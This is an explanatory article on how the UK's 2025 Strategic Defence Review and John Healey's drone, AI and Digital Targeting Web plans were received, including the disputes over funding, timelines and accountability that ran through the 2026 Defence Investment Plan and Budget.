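# Reception and criticism of John Healey's AI and drone defence agenda

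## What Healey proposed and who responded

John Healey, a Labour politician, was the United Kingdom's Defence Secretary from July 2024 to June 2026. In office, he promised to rebuild the armed forces around drones, artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, meaning machines' ability to carry out some tasks without continuous human direction. His promises were based on the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), a study of all of British defence that the government published on 2 June 2025. Three outsiders led it: Lord Robertson, a former Secretary-General of NATO; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired commander; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy specialist. Healey accepted all 62 of their recommendations. He said that the Defence Investment Plan (DIP) would set out the spending in the autumn.

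Many critics of the agenda agreed with its direction. They objected that ministers had not found the money, that the work went too slowly, or that nobody could check the promises. Others wanted firmer safeguards, or thought Healey and the reviewers expected too much of drones and AI. Healey resigned before the DIP appeared, so criticism of that plan concerns a document another minister signed.

### The promises of June 2025

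Healey told the House of Commons on the day of publication that the Army would become "10 times more lethal" by combining drones, autonomy and AI with the "heavy metal" of tanks and artillery (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Royal Navy would become a "hybrid Navy" of nuclear submarines, crewed warships and autonomous vessels. Its carriers would have Europe's first air wings to combine jets and drones, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) would add autonomous fighters to its F-35s and Typhoons. He also wanted to enlarge the Army to at least 76,000 full-time soldiers during the next Parliament.

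Healey based his reasoning on the war in Ukraine. In his foreword to the UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), he wrote that drones now killed more people in that war than traditional artillery, and that whoever got new technology to their forces quickest would win.

Lethality here means a force's capacity to find and destroy targets. The reviewers were a little more careful than Healey about promising to increase it. They described "Recce-Strike", a new way of fighting for the Army, as "aiming to deliver a ten-fold increase in lethality". In his foreword and his statement, Healey said the government "will" do this.

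The proposals rest on a "high-low mix", which combines a few expensive crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles with many cheaper, often uncrewed ones. The UK Defence Journal, a defence news site, described the cheap end as autonomous and expendable equipment that gives the forces greater mass. For the Army, the reviewers offered rough proportions, which Army Technology quoted. Crewed platforms would make up 20% of the mix and control the rest. Reusable systems, such as drones that survive repeated missions, would make up 40%, and "consumables" the other 40%. Consumables include ordinary shells and missiles, so drones would account for less than 80% of the mix. This approach lets a commander risk cheap machines in the most exposed positions instead of soldiers and costly vehicles. The reviewers saw no scope for cutting the number of regular troops, even as the forces came to rely more on autonomy.

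### How the Digital Targeting Web is meant to work

The Digital Targeting Web (DTW) would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services to supply targets for a large stock of drones and missiles. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a series of connected systems rather than a single piece of technology. Sensors detect a threat, "deciders" identify it and choose a response, and "effectors" carry out the response, usually with a weapon but possibly with a cyber operation.

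POST gives a hypothetical case in which a sensor on a Royal Navy ship picks up several enemy drones flying towards a British base on an island. The ship destroys some, but the others get past. Digital systems automatically pass the ship's data to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the remaining drones. Ground forces at the base receive the same information, track the drones and prepare their own air defences.

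AI would work in the middle of that chain. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which the UK government wrote to tell companies what the forces need, describes software that would sift large volumes of surveillance data, rank possible targets by risk and recommend what to do. Human operators would then check the recommendation against the rules of engagement, and the book lists keeping humans "in the loop" as a requirement.

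Healey announced the project on 29 May 2025, a few days before the SDR, and promised more than £1 billion for it in the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. The reviewers wanted delivery in 2027, and POST records a commitment to a basic working version in 2026. Ukraine already had a comparable system, DELTA, which its digital ministry credited with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. The British Army took a prototype of Project ASGARD, its contribution to the project, to a NATO exercise in Estonia the same year.

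### Two sums of about £5 billion

Ministers twice attached a figure of about £5 billion to this technology, a year apart, and the two are easy to confuse.

The first, the UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, came out with the SDR. In it, ministers promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament and nearly £1 billion for directed energy weapons, chiefly lasers for shooting down drones and other targets. They said more than £2 billion of the autonomy money was new. That fits Healey's pledge to the Commons to "double" investment in autonomous systems, and implies that roughly half of the autonomy money was already in the department's plans. Ministers listed the money for the targeting web as a separate announcement.

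The reviewers also wanted the Ministry of Defence (MOD) to spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year. The UK Defence Journal reported this as 10% of the overall defence budget, a far larger sum.

The second figure, from the DIP of June 2026, is more than £5 billion over four years for drones and other uncrewed systems. Ministers promised this money in the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, which lists uncrewed missile vessels for the Navy and up to 24 armed drones that would fly alongside the Army's Apache helicopters by 2030. *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocates £1.5 billion of the total to the hybrid Navy and £1.6 billion to Army drones and ASGARD, with a separate line of £1.8 billion for the targeting web.

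The closest comparison is therefore between the £4 billion for autonomy in 2025 and the £5 billion in 2026. The two periods overlap, so adding the two sums would probably count some of the money twice. Ministers gave no split in the 2026 announcement or in the plan's foreword and summary.

### From the review to the Budget

- 2 June 2025: the government published the SDR, and Healey told MPs that the DIP would follow in the autumn.
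- End of 2025: the autumn passed without a plan. Shephard Media, a defence publisher, reported at the new year that the DIP had been due by the end of December and had still not appeared.
- March 2026: witnesses told the Commons Defence Committee how the delay was affecting industry.
- 11 June 2026: Healey resigned over defence funding and posted his letter on X, as reported by Hill (2026), in *UK Defence Secretary resigns over inadequate funds*.
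- 12 June 2026: Dan Jarvis had the job by the next day, according to Harding (2026), in *Keir Starmer names new defence secretary after shock rebellion*.
- 22 June 2026: Starmer, the Prime Minister, announced his own resignation, Army Technology (2026) reported.
- 30 June 2026: Starmer launched the DIP. Army Technology noted that it gave clarity on funding for four years, where the government had earlier spoken of ten.
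- July 2026: Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and made Healey Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister in charge of the Treasury. Downing Street called the appointment a "signal of intent" on defence but would not commit to spending 3% of national output by 2030, according to Young (2026), in *Defence stocks jump on Healey, then No 10 hedges*.
- 28 October 2026: on the day of his Budget, Healey said that "reprioritization" in other departments would fill a £4.7 billion gap in the DIP, as reported in Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026).

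Jarvis did not keep the defence job for long. *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by 21 July the country had again changed both its Prime Minister and its Defence Secretary. Under Burnham, the post went to Wes Streeting, who still held it on 12 November, the date of the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting speech at Atlantic Future Forum* (2026).

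The handover in June makes it harder to say who is responsible for the DIP. Much of the work on it happened while Healey was in office, but the government said at the launch that Jarvis had spent two weeks "refocusing" it. It is therefore harder to blame Healey for the contents of the published plan than for its absence in early 2026, when he still ran the department.

### The first reactions

The initial reception was fairly warm. In ADS's *UK Strategic Defence Review 2025 published* (2025), a round-up from the trade body for British aerospace and defence firms, the chief executive of the warship builder Babcock welcomed "the direction of travel". Some of Healey's opponents in the Commons agreed, including Sir James Cleverly, a Conservative former Foreign Secretary, though he asked why the review was so timid and so slow. On the left, the Green MP Ellie Chowns and the independent Zarah Sultana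 objected to the spending itself and wanted the money to go to housing, public services and the poor.

Two days after the SDR was published, Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London, gave a longer assessment in *The UK Strategic Defence Review draws the right lessons from Ukraine* (2025). The institute's analysts approved of the plans for shared digital systems, a wider range of suppliers, and munitions factories that could raise production quickly in a long war. They were less sure that any of these plans would be carried out. Earlier reviews had also promised to use new technology, and the faults in British procurement were already well known. The SDR kept most of the country's existing commitments, so even a budget of 3% of national output would be tight. It was also based on the assumption that the United States would remain Britain's main military partner.

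One of their doubts was whether Stormcloud, an existing Navy project, could become the single secret-level computing cloud that the reviewers wanted for all of defence, or whether the two had incompatible requirements. The targeting web depends on resolving questions like this, because the services cannot pass targets to each other if each keeps its data in a separate system.

Grace Cassy, who had worked on the review, defended it in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025). She wrote that defence projects worth more than £20 million took an average of 6.5 years to procure, and that the reviewers wanted purchases such as drones and software to take three months. She warned that without trusted networks and shared data, "talk of deploying AI and drones will remain just talk". She thought investors would learn over the next two years whether Britain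 offered a real market for defence technology.

In *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, found "real ambition" in the document. In a second article, *Strategic Defence Review*, RUSI's analysts had trouble working out what the proposed "Integrated Force", a single force designed from the top, would mean in practice. George Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, conceded that a tenfold rise in lethality might sound vague, but pointed to the ASGARD trials as a tangible step. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that researches and opposes armed drones, worries instead about what such weapons do once the armed forces have them.

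In the Commons on the first day, the Liberal Democrat MP Mike Martin said that cyber, drones and AI were "right and proper" but that the British military was tiny. He asked whether Healey accepted that the lesson from Ukraine was to have a large force with good enough technology. Healey said yes, and added that Britain did not plan to fight alone. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him to confirm that the review's many references to AI meant AI under British control. Healey replied that industry needed to innovate and expand production, but did not answer her question about AI.

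Far more of the debate was about money. Tan Dhesi, the Labour chair of the cross-party Defence Committee, which scrutinises the MOD, welcomed the review but warned that it was only as effective as the spending review due later that month. James Cartlidge, the Conservative defence spokesman, said that without funding, the SDR was "an empty wish list". Helen Maguire, for the Liberal Democrats, supported the recommendations but called them "a shopping list without the money to pay for it". Healey told both Cartlidge and Maguire that he was confident defence spending would reach 3% of national output in the next Parliament. Dhesi's committee later took evidence from all three reviewers.

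## The case that the plan was not funded, and Healey's answers

When Labour took office in July 2024, Healey inherited a ten-year MOD equipment plan that already cost more than the department expected to have. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, put the gap at £16.9 billion, according to Dods Political Intelligence's explainer on the DIP. The reviewers then added new ambitions but named almost nothing the forces should stop doing. Ministers had to either increase the budget substantially or make large cuts, and critics said Healey had secured neither.

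In June 2025 Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, calculated that raising defence spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2027 would bring in about £6 billion extra a year. The reviewers also counted on about £6 billion in efficiency savings. This was almost the only offsetting reduction Savill could find, and he doubted it would materialise. Ministers had promised similar savings in 2015, and Nick Houghton, the head of the armed forces at the time, later called them the product of "collective self-delusion". In November 2024 Healey had retired some equipment early, but that saved only £500 million over several years, about 3% of the gap the NAO had found.

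The programme after 2027 therefore depended on defence spending reaching 3% of GDP. Savill noted that members of the review team had explicitly said they thought it affordable only if spending rose to that level in the early 2030s. The government had set no date for reaching 3%.

### Cartlidge's case in June 2025

Cartlidge based his attack on that missing date. In the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, he pointed out that Healey had called 3% a "certainty" in a newspaper interview on the Thursday but only an "ambition" by the weekend. Cartlidge, a former Treasury minister, said the reason was that the Treasury had not approved a plan to pay for it. He expected the Treasury to first demand billions of pounds of cuts to existing programmes, and said the reviewers had "dodged" those cuts. He called the promised ships and submarines a "fantasy fleet" and asked Healey to confirm that the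 new measures came to less than £10 billion over five years.

Healey did not answer that last question. He repeated his confidence in reaching 3% and said the review was deliverable because the reviewers had worked with a budget of 2.5% from the start. He then criticised the Conservatives' record, saying their drone strategy had been unfunded, with "more pictures than words", and their pledge of 2.5% had never appeared in a Budget. These are reasonable points against Cartlidge's party, but he still gave no date for reaching 3%. Six months later he was still telling MPs "we have an ambition for 3% in the next Parliament", as reported in UK Defence Journal's *UK to reach 3% defence spend next Parliament, Healey says*.

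### The hearing of 27 January 2026

Healey faced his longest questioning on the subject at the Defence Committee, and much of it came from Labour MPs (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

Fred Thomas began by asking whether Healey's priority for DIP funding was having forces ready to fight in eastern Europe within 12 months or preparing for the 2030s. Healey called such questions "quite narrow" and said the priorities were in the SDR, including its 62 recommendations. Thomas replied, "You cannot have 62 priorities." Healey then listed things he had already done, such as a £9 billion housing strategy and a new cyber command, but did not rank the remaining priorities.

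Dhesi raised a report in *The Times* of a £28 billion shortfall and said the Prime Minister had reportedly been "livid" on learning that the review was not fully costed. Healey warned him not to take press reports at face value. He said that when the government published the SDR, it was "fully affordable within the financial commitments that we made". He cited £6 billion more in the budget than the year before and £270 billion of spending over the Parliament, but did not give a different figure for the gap. The £270 billion alone could not establish whether the plan was affordable, because that also depended on the cost of the commitments. The MOD had not published an equipment plan since 2023.

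Calvin Bailey said the MOD's own estimate of the inherited gap ran from £7 billion to £29 billion. Under their terms of reference, the reviewers had to identify where the forces could "reprioritise" to make room for new investment, which Healey confirmed. Yet the finished review had "no down arrows", meaning it listed nothing to reduce. Bailey asked several times who had removed that task from the reviewers, and when. Healey said he could not follow the question, and Emma Lewell restated it more plainly.

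Healey eventually answered that the SDR was always a strategic document. He said "disinvestment decisions" had to happen, but "those are for us, not the strategic reviewers". He had already made some during the review, retiring Puma helicopters, two amphibious assault ships and the Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone. This division of labour is defensible because ministers, unlike outside reviewers, answer to Parliament for cuts. But it is hard to reconcile with the review's terms of reference, and Healey said only that MPs could "take a view" on whether the review had met them.

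Lewell then read out some of the costlier recommendations, among them 12 F-35A jets, up to 12 attack submarines and 7,000 long-range missiles, and asked if there was money for them. Healey pointed to the £270 billion and to the promises to spend 3% and then 3.5% of GDP. He said these gave defence a "certain decade" of rising budgets, within which he could pace the spending. He also told Bailey that the investment plan "will be affordable".

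### The committee's letter of 3 March

The committee was not satisfied. In *The Strategic Defence Review and the Defence Investment Plan*, Dhesi (2026) put six questions to Healey and asked for answers by 2 April. He quoted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, who had told the committee in January that the SDR "did not give us specific areas in which we should disinvest". The Chief therefore agreed with the MPs about what was missing, but they differed over whose job it had been to provide it.

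Dhesi asked what Healey understood the SDR's "down arrows" to be, and whether he had always meant to keep decisions about equipment away from the reviewers. He also asked whether the budget figures the reviewers had worked from allowed for the cost of resettling Afghans after a data breach, and whether the MOD had discovered any other large costs after handing the figures over. If it had, the SDR could have been affordable according to those figures in June 2025 but not in practice, without anyone having misled Parliament.

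### Why Healey resigned

Healey gave his reasons in his letter to Starmer of 11 June 2026, which LabourList (2026) printed in full. He had first seen the whole financial settlement for the DIP on the Monday of that week. He objected first to its size. Money already promised would take defence spending to 2.6% of GDP in 2027, and the settlement would raise it to "just 2.68%" in 2030. He was "certain" that Britain had to set 2030 as the date for reaching 3%. He also objected that the extra money came late, while the pressure on the forces was greatest in the first two years. He wrote that accepting the settlement would force him to reduce the forces' readiness and put personnel on operations at greater risk.

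Healey did not single out drones or AI in the letter. It is evidence that he thought the whole defence budget was too small, but it doesn't show that the settlement would have cut the technology programmes in particular.

Healey was asking for 3% of GDP in 2030, roughly £10.6 billion more that year than the 2.68% Starmer had offered. *UK Defence Secretary's resignation over funding raises awkward questions* (2026), by the defence intelligence publisher Janes, valued that 2.68% at about £89 billion. This implies a GDP of about £3,320 billion, of which 3% is £99.6 billion.

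The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, put the extra cost of reaching 3% higher, at £17.3 billion in 2029-30, according to MercoPress' *UK Government aims to spend 3% of GDP on defense by 2030* (2026). That is about 0.5% of GDP on Janes's figure, so the OBR probably measured from a baseline nearer 2.5% than 2.68%.

Starmer (2026) replied the same day in *2026 Letter to John Healey Following his Resignation*. He agreed that the country had "to go further" and said the DIP did so, with an "unprecedented increase" paid for by moving money from other departments. He did not mention 2.68% or 3%. He also said that "irresponsible borrowing" would put at risk the strong public finances that help keep the country safe. This may have been a response to Healey's claim that there were "credible ways" to raise the money multinationally, as other European countries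 were doing. Healey had not spelled these out.

Others took Healey's side. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, resigned the same day and called the plan "neither transformative enough, nor sufficiently funded", though he said he had not been involved in it. In *John Healey resigns as defence secretary over MoD funding row* (2026), RUSI warned of a "significant loss of planning certainty" for the forces and industry.

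The criticism that probably hurt the government most came from one of its own reviewers, Sir Richard Barrons. In *John Healey's resignation highlights profound strategic failure in the UK government's approach*, Barrons (2026) wrote that ministers had decided "not to fully fund" a review they had commissioned and endorsed. He blamed the government as a whole for refusing to pay, and did not blame Healey. He argued that the British public sector spends around £1.3 trillion a year, so finding more for defence was a question of priority. Healey's £10.6 billion is less than 1% of that. Starmer's difficulty was that the money would have to come every year, from departments with their own claims on it.

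### Did the resignation contradict the January assurance?

The resignation letter came less than five months after the plan was described as "fully affordable". Healey's defence is that the world changed in between. He wrote that demands on defence had "increased still further" since January, and listed British leadership of a military mission in the Strait of Hormuz and of a NATO mission in the Arctic, more Russian activity, and a promise to send troops to Ukraine after a ceasefire. He repeated the point in the Commons on 16 June, saying that NATO now told its members to prepare for war with Russia within five years (Healey, 2026, *2026 Personal Statement in the House of Commons*).

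His wording in January can also be read as consistent with his request in June, when he asked Starmer to set a date for reaching 3%. In January he had said that the SDR was affordable when the government published it, within the commitments it had made, which included the ambition to reach 3% in the next Parliament. A general election is due by 2029, so a 2030 target falls within that commitment.

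New demands cannot explain everything, because Dhesi asked about the £28 billion gap in January, before the events that Healey listed. Healey also wrote in his letter that work across government, "completed in January", had "confirmed the scale of the challenge", and that the SDR's new era for defence "required further investment". His January evidence and his letter can both be literally true. But he may well have known when he appeared before the committee on 27 January that the existing budget would not be enough, and he left out that point, the most important one, when the MPs asked him directly.

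### What the published plan contained

Jarvis presented the DIP to Parliament on 30 June. The UK government put total defence spending at £297.7 billion over the four years to 2029-30, which ministers rounded to £298 billion. The main lines below come from the plan and the breakdown in Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026).

| Area | Four-year total | Share of £297.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarines, warheads and related work | £63.6 billion | 21.4% |
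| Air | £27.8 billion | 9.3% |
| Land | £19.2 billion | 6.4% |
| Naval | £18.0 billion | 6.0% |
| Weapons and munitions | £11.1 billion | 3.7% |
| Drones and other uncrewed systems (spread across other lines) | over £5 billion | about 1.7% |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | 0.6% |

Ministers called this Britain's largest ever investment in drone warfare, but it is less than 2% of the defence budget. That budget includes pay, housing and fuel, so a slightly fairer comparison is with the £125 billion of capital spending, which covers equipment and buildings. The investment is about 4% of that. Even so, the nuclear programme will receive more than twelve times as much as all the uncrewed systems together. This imbalance predates Healey's tenure. Around half of spending on defence equipment in 2023–24 went on the nuclear deterrent, according to the IFS, an economic research institute.

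An MOD official told Janes that £11.6 billion of the extra £15 billion was new cash. The other £3.4 billion came from moving risks, such as the cost of security guarantees for Ukraine, from the MOD's books to the Treasury's. Jarvis, in *Defence Investment Plan*, told MPs that most of the £15 billion was for day-to-day spending on training and on keeping ships and aircraft available, leaving less than half for new equipment.

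Jarvis said he had secured £1.5 billion more than was on offer when he took the job, which implies that Healey turned down about £13.5 billion. He had also redirected a further £1 billion within the plan towards the way "war is waged today". Janes analysts thought the total was very similar to the one Healey had rejected. But they found that Jarvis had addressed the complaint about timing, because the budget now grows fastest in 2027-28, at 8.1%, then by less than 4% in each of the next two years. The government expects defence spending to reach 2.7% of GDP in 2027-28 and to be at the same level at the end of the decade.

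Those percentages are in dispute. Janes puts spending at just under 2.3% of GDP in 2029, counting only the MOD's budget and defence pensions. The government's figure also includes non-military security and intelligence. Ben Wallace, a Conservative former Defence Secretary, called the claim of 2.6% for 2027 false and said the real number was 2.13%.

The plan contained some of the cuts the committee had looked for. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Dhesi pressed the defence minister Luke Pollard on the loss of the planned Type 83 destroyer and the early retirement of the Wildcat helicopter. Pollard said the department had changed some decisions on retiring equipment from one Defence Secretary to the next, and had brought forward cheaper weapons. Ministers also promised to start work on new equipment only once the MOD's top official judged it affordable within the whole budget. The rule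 is meant to stop the MOD from starting work it cannot afford, the practice that had produced the inherited gap.

Cartlidge called the DIP "too little, too late" in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026). He said the Chief of the Defence Staff had asked for £28 billion over four years and that the plan met "barely half" of it (£15 billion, or 54%). He asked why 2.68% was good enough for Jarvis if it had been a resigning matter for Healey. Jarvis answered that the figure would be 2.7%, which is 2.68% rounded up. The Liberal Democrats complained that air defence would get hundreds of millions of pounds less than the SDR recommended. The plan allocates £790 million to it, compared with the £1 billion Healey had announced in 2025.

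Healey spoke from the back benches, welcoming the extra money and asking Jarvis to agree that the government still needed a "clear, credible funding plan" to reach 3%. Jarvis agreed and said that defence would be the first priority at the next spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years.

### Healey at the Treasury

When Healey became Chancellor in July, he took over a plan that was not fully funded. UK Defence Journal's *Treasury sets out how defence boost is to be funded* reports that his predecessor, Rachel Reeves, had found most of the £15 billion by cutting other departments' capital budgets, including roads and energy. When Starmer launched the plan, the government still had to find the other £4.7 billion, almost a third of the new money, and Reeves had left that until the autumn.

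In August, The Spectator Australia reported that Healey would not commit to raising defence spending to 3% by 2030, which he had made a condition of staying in office two months earlier. His allies reasoned that there was not enough cash to both fill the funding gap in the DIP and meet the target. Burnham rejected the suggestion of backsliding, saying in AJ Bell's *UK PM picked chancellor "because of his commitment to defence"* that he had chosen Healey "precisely because of his commitment to defence". Two days before the Budget, Burnham went further and said it would show how spending would reach 3% by 2030, according to Jones (2026) in *Budget to set path to 3 per cent defence spend by 2030*.

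In the Budget of 28 October, Healey took the missing £4.7 billion from other departments, Defense News reported. Health lost £1 billion from its capital budget over four years, according to the Health Service Journal's *Treasury takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026). Healey also gave "a target date for 3% in 2030", which Starmer had refused him in June, but he left the details of how to reach it to the 2027 spending review, as Jarvis had.

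In the Defence Committee's *Budget* (2026), Dhesi was pleased that the DIP now had its full funding, but said the committee had hoped for a "precise pathway" to 3% and that the government had "lamentably" delayed key decisions. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, called the announcement a "plan to have a plan", while Lord Robertson welcomed it.

Healey has little money in reserve for the 3% target. In his *Budget 2026 speech* (Healey, 2026), he told MPs that he had £15 billion of headroom in 2029-30 against his rule that taxes must cover day-to-day spending. The OBR estimates that reaching 3% that year would cost £17.3 billion. The comparison is rough because some defence spending is capital, which the rule excludes. In the same speech, he rejected broad tax rises and "slashing public services". Forces News reported that in November 2025 the OBR put the extra cost of reaching the later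 NATO target of 3.5% by 2035 at £32 billion in that year's money.

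## The case that it was too slow and too vague to check

Six months into Healey's time in office, and before the SDR appeared, the Defence Committee warned of a "say-do gap" between how much the MOD talked about AI and how much it used it. Emma Lewell, who chaired the sub-committee that found the gap, presented the committee's report to the Commons on 13 January 2025, in a statement printed in Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The sub-committee found that the MOD had chosen the right priorities but could not say what steps it would take to achieve them.

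The MPs had mostly examined documents from the previous government, including its 2022 defence AI strategy. Their findings were therefore about the department Healey inherited, though Lewell said they had seen no sign that he planned to depart far from those documents.

The committee wanted the MOD to spell out what expertise it lacked and to let specialists move between the forces and technology companies. The MOD also had to get better at collecting, labelling and sharing the data it needs to train military AI models. The Digital Backbone, the shared networks and cloud services that those models would depend on, was behind schedule. In procurement, the MOD was used to spending 10 to 15 years with a large contractor on a single type of ship, tank or aircraft, which suits software badly. Smaller firms needed quicker security clearances and clearer requirements from the MOD.

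The services were also each developing AI separately, which led to duplication. A one-star officer, roughly a brigadier, ran the Defence AI Centre, and the MPs could not work out where it was based. Lewell admitted that the sub-committee had not received all the information it asked for, so its picture of the department was incomplete.

Ministers addressed some of these complaints in the DIP, 17 months later. The UK government set aside £100 million over four years for Taskforce RAID, a team that reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. It works in sprints of six to nine months on military AI projects, including planning software and swarms of uncrewed systems. Ministers also promised to develop the AI centre and recruit specialists. But they had not yet set out their new overall approach to AI, and each area of defence would write its own plan for carrying it out, which could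 bring back the duplication the committee had criticised.

### Ten times more lethal

In June 2025 Savill made a similar complaint about the SDR in an article for RUSI. He pointed out that most of the review's targets were for setting up institutions and processes, such as a new approach to industry by March 2026 and a new training policy by January 2026. The DTW was one of the few military capabilities with a date. The reviewers wanted 7,000 new long-range weapons but did not describe them, and they wanted the RAF to use more uncrewed aircraft without saying what the mix should be. Savill feared that the MOD could rebrand existing projects and call almost any change "transformational".

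To check the promise to make the Army ten times more lethal, MPs would need a measure, a starting figure and a deadline, and the reviewers supplied none of these. The Army could measure how many targets it can destroy in a day, the distance at which it can hit them, or the time between spotting a target and firing. It could improve one of these tenfold and leave the others much as they were.

The head of the Army already had a goal of doubling its combat power by 2027 and doubling it again by 2030, a fourfold increase overall. Savill could not tell how this fitted with Healey's goal. The two can be compared only if combat power and lethality are the same thing, and in that case the Army would still need a further 2.5-fold increase to reach Healey's figure.

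Healey's successor retained the promise. In the DIP's summary, ministers committed over £20 billion to "rapidly multiply the Army's lethality by ten times" with autonomous systems, long-range missiles, AI and armoured vehicles. The passage gives no timing beyond "rapidly".

The reviewers avoided detailed targets because they wanted constant innovation, so that the forces could change as threats and technology did. Earlier defence reviews had set a fixed design for the forces and a date for delivering it. According to a House of Lords Library briefing of July 2026, the reviewers also called counts of people and platforms "outdated and inadequate", arguing that military strength now comes from networks of crewed and uncrewed systems. Savill thought the case against a fixed design had some justification. A detailed equipment list for 2035 could commit the Army to drones that no longer work against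 enemy jamming.

But this is an argument against fixing the equipment in advance, and the MOD could still say what the equipment should achieve. For example, it could state how many targets a brigade should be able to hit in a day by 2030 and let the Army decide which drones or guns to use.

The reviewers did set firm procurement deadlines. They wanted the MOD to sign contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. Anyone with the MOD's records could check these, although equipment may still take years to reach the field after a contract is signed.

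The DIP added dates for the equipment itself. Ministers aim to have a prototype uncrewed missile vessel and extra-large underwater drones in service by 2030. They allocated £300 million to start an autonomous jet programme, with a demonstrator flying by the same year. That target is easier to check than Healey's 2025 promise that the RAF would add autonomous fighters. It also suggests that the RAF will wait until the 2030s for autonomous jets it can use in combat, unless the programme runs ahead of the demonstrator's schedule.

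### The moving deadline for the targeting web

The Digital Targeting Web (DTW) was hard to assess, although its date, budget and personal backing from Healey should have made it the easiest part of the agenda to check. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (October 2025), by RUSI researcher Noah Sylvia and Major Laurence Thomson, found that the DTW was neither a project nor a programme and had no defined end state. Officials had told companies that the objective was to increase the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030, but not by how much. This left the MOD free to adopt new technology as it appeared, but the only way to judge success was to say whether the forces were more integrated than before.

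Responsibility was also split. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, which runs cyber and other shared capabilities, was accountable for the results. The National Armaments Director Group, the MOD's procurement arm, handled the technical side, and each service managed its own targeting systems. The command could coordinate the others but had little power to make them act. Sylvia and Thomson noted that a lack of authority over money and organisations had already held back the Digital Backbone.

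Dedicated money would not arrive until 2027, though the first version was due by the end of 2026. Until then, companies had to work through existing MOD contracts or work unpaid and hope for payment later. Small software firms often cannot wait for payment as long as a large contractor can, and small firms were among the suppliers Healey most wanted to attract.

Sylvia and Thomson also reported a commitment to full operational capability by the end of 2027. MPs spent the next few months trying to get ministers to confirm dates. In a written answer on 10 December 2025, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that the first elements would come in 2026 (Ministry of Defence, *Military Intelligence*, 2025). Officials were still defining these elements, and there was no target date for the full web. In January he said that the first version would digitise "selected targeting processes" (Ministry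 of Defence, *Military Intelligence*, 2026).

Later that month, Pollard told MPs that the Ministry of Defence would not give a date for "full" implementation because targeting would need "constant evolution". On the same day, another MP asked whether the 2027 web was on schedule. Pollard replied that the ministry was "progressing plans" and had set up a new office to coordinate the work. When an MP asked in April which month of 2026 the first version would arrive, the Ministry of Defence's *Navy* (2026) gave the date only as "in 2026".

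Pollard had a point, since software like this is never finished. But two months after that last answer, ministers did give a rough date. The Defence Investment Plan said the Digital Targeting Web would reach "its full operating capability" between 2030 and 2035, at least two years later than the deadline Sylvia and Thomson had reported. The Strategic Defence Review had recommended only that the MOD "deliver" a web in 2027, without specifying full capability. The MOD could therefore switch on a partial system next year and say it had kept Healey's promise.

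The DTW has still made progress. An early version was tested with the UK Commando Force in Norway, and Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin told Janes in March 2026 that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year. In May, hundreds of soldiers used the DTW in an exercise as part of Project ASGARD. In July, the Ministry of Defence said it was using common standards to align ASGARD with the other services' targeting projects. The ministry gave another MP no single date for making the DTW work with NATO allies' systems, saying it was building this in throughout.

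The most recent outside assessment, Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (RUSI, 3 November 2026), concluded that the DTW had "progressed significantly" and had strong foundations, but that gaps remained in putting it into practice. Sylvia recommended giving the DTW's leaders more authority and resources, publishing the technical standards, and sending industry clearer signals about funding. He had raised versions of all these problems a year earlier. He also wanted the MOD to test the web at a realistic scale.

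As of early December 2026, the MOD does not appear to have announced delivery of the web's first version, which is due within weeks. The web depends on a secret-level cloud that had already missed two deadlines by late 2025. In the DIP, ministers promised a first version of the cloud "later in 2026".

### What the late investment plan held up

Some of this delay stems from the DIP. Shortly before the plan came out, Savill's *The Curious Case of the Delayed Investment Plan*, published by RUSI, listed the decisions waiting for it. The Army could not know whether ASGARD would spread to the whole force, and the Navy did not know which large ships its uncrewed vessels would work with. Without the plan, drone experiments would remain "side projects" and the DTW would "survive on scraps".

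The MOD's own digital team described a similar problem in February 2026. It wrote in Defence Digital's *Building on the progress of the past year and moving forward* (2026) that its work to set a clearer direction for the Digital Backbone would mature as "priorities, funding and business cases become clearer". In May, POST warned that the delay might affect what the DTW could do and when. New drone funding also had to wait for the DIP, which included £310 million for Army surveillance, part of it for a replacement for the retired Watchkeeper.

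At the Defence Committee's hearing on 27 January 2026, Michelle Scrogham, whose constituency includes the Barrow submarine shipyard, told Healey that some suppliers were cutting staff while they waited, because they did not know which signals would "turn into actual orders" (*The work of the Secretary of State for Defence*, 2026). Healey pointed again to the decade of rising budgets and said that the missing plan had not stopped him buying. Over the past year or so, the MOD had awarded more than 1,100 major contracts, with 84% going to British-based firms.

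His figures show that procurement continued, but not how many of the contracts were for drones or AI, or how much reached smaller suppliers. The example he gave Scrogham was a £450 million contract with Leonardo, a large manufacturer, to upgrade the radars on Typhoon jets. Earlier in the hearing he had mentioned a plan to spend £2.5 billion a year with small firms and a fund of up to £20 million for defence technology start-ups, both closer to her concern.

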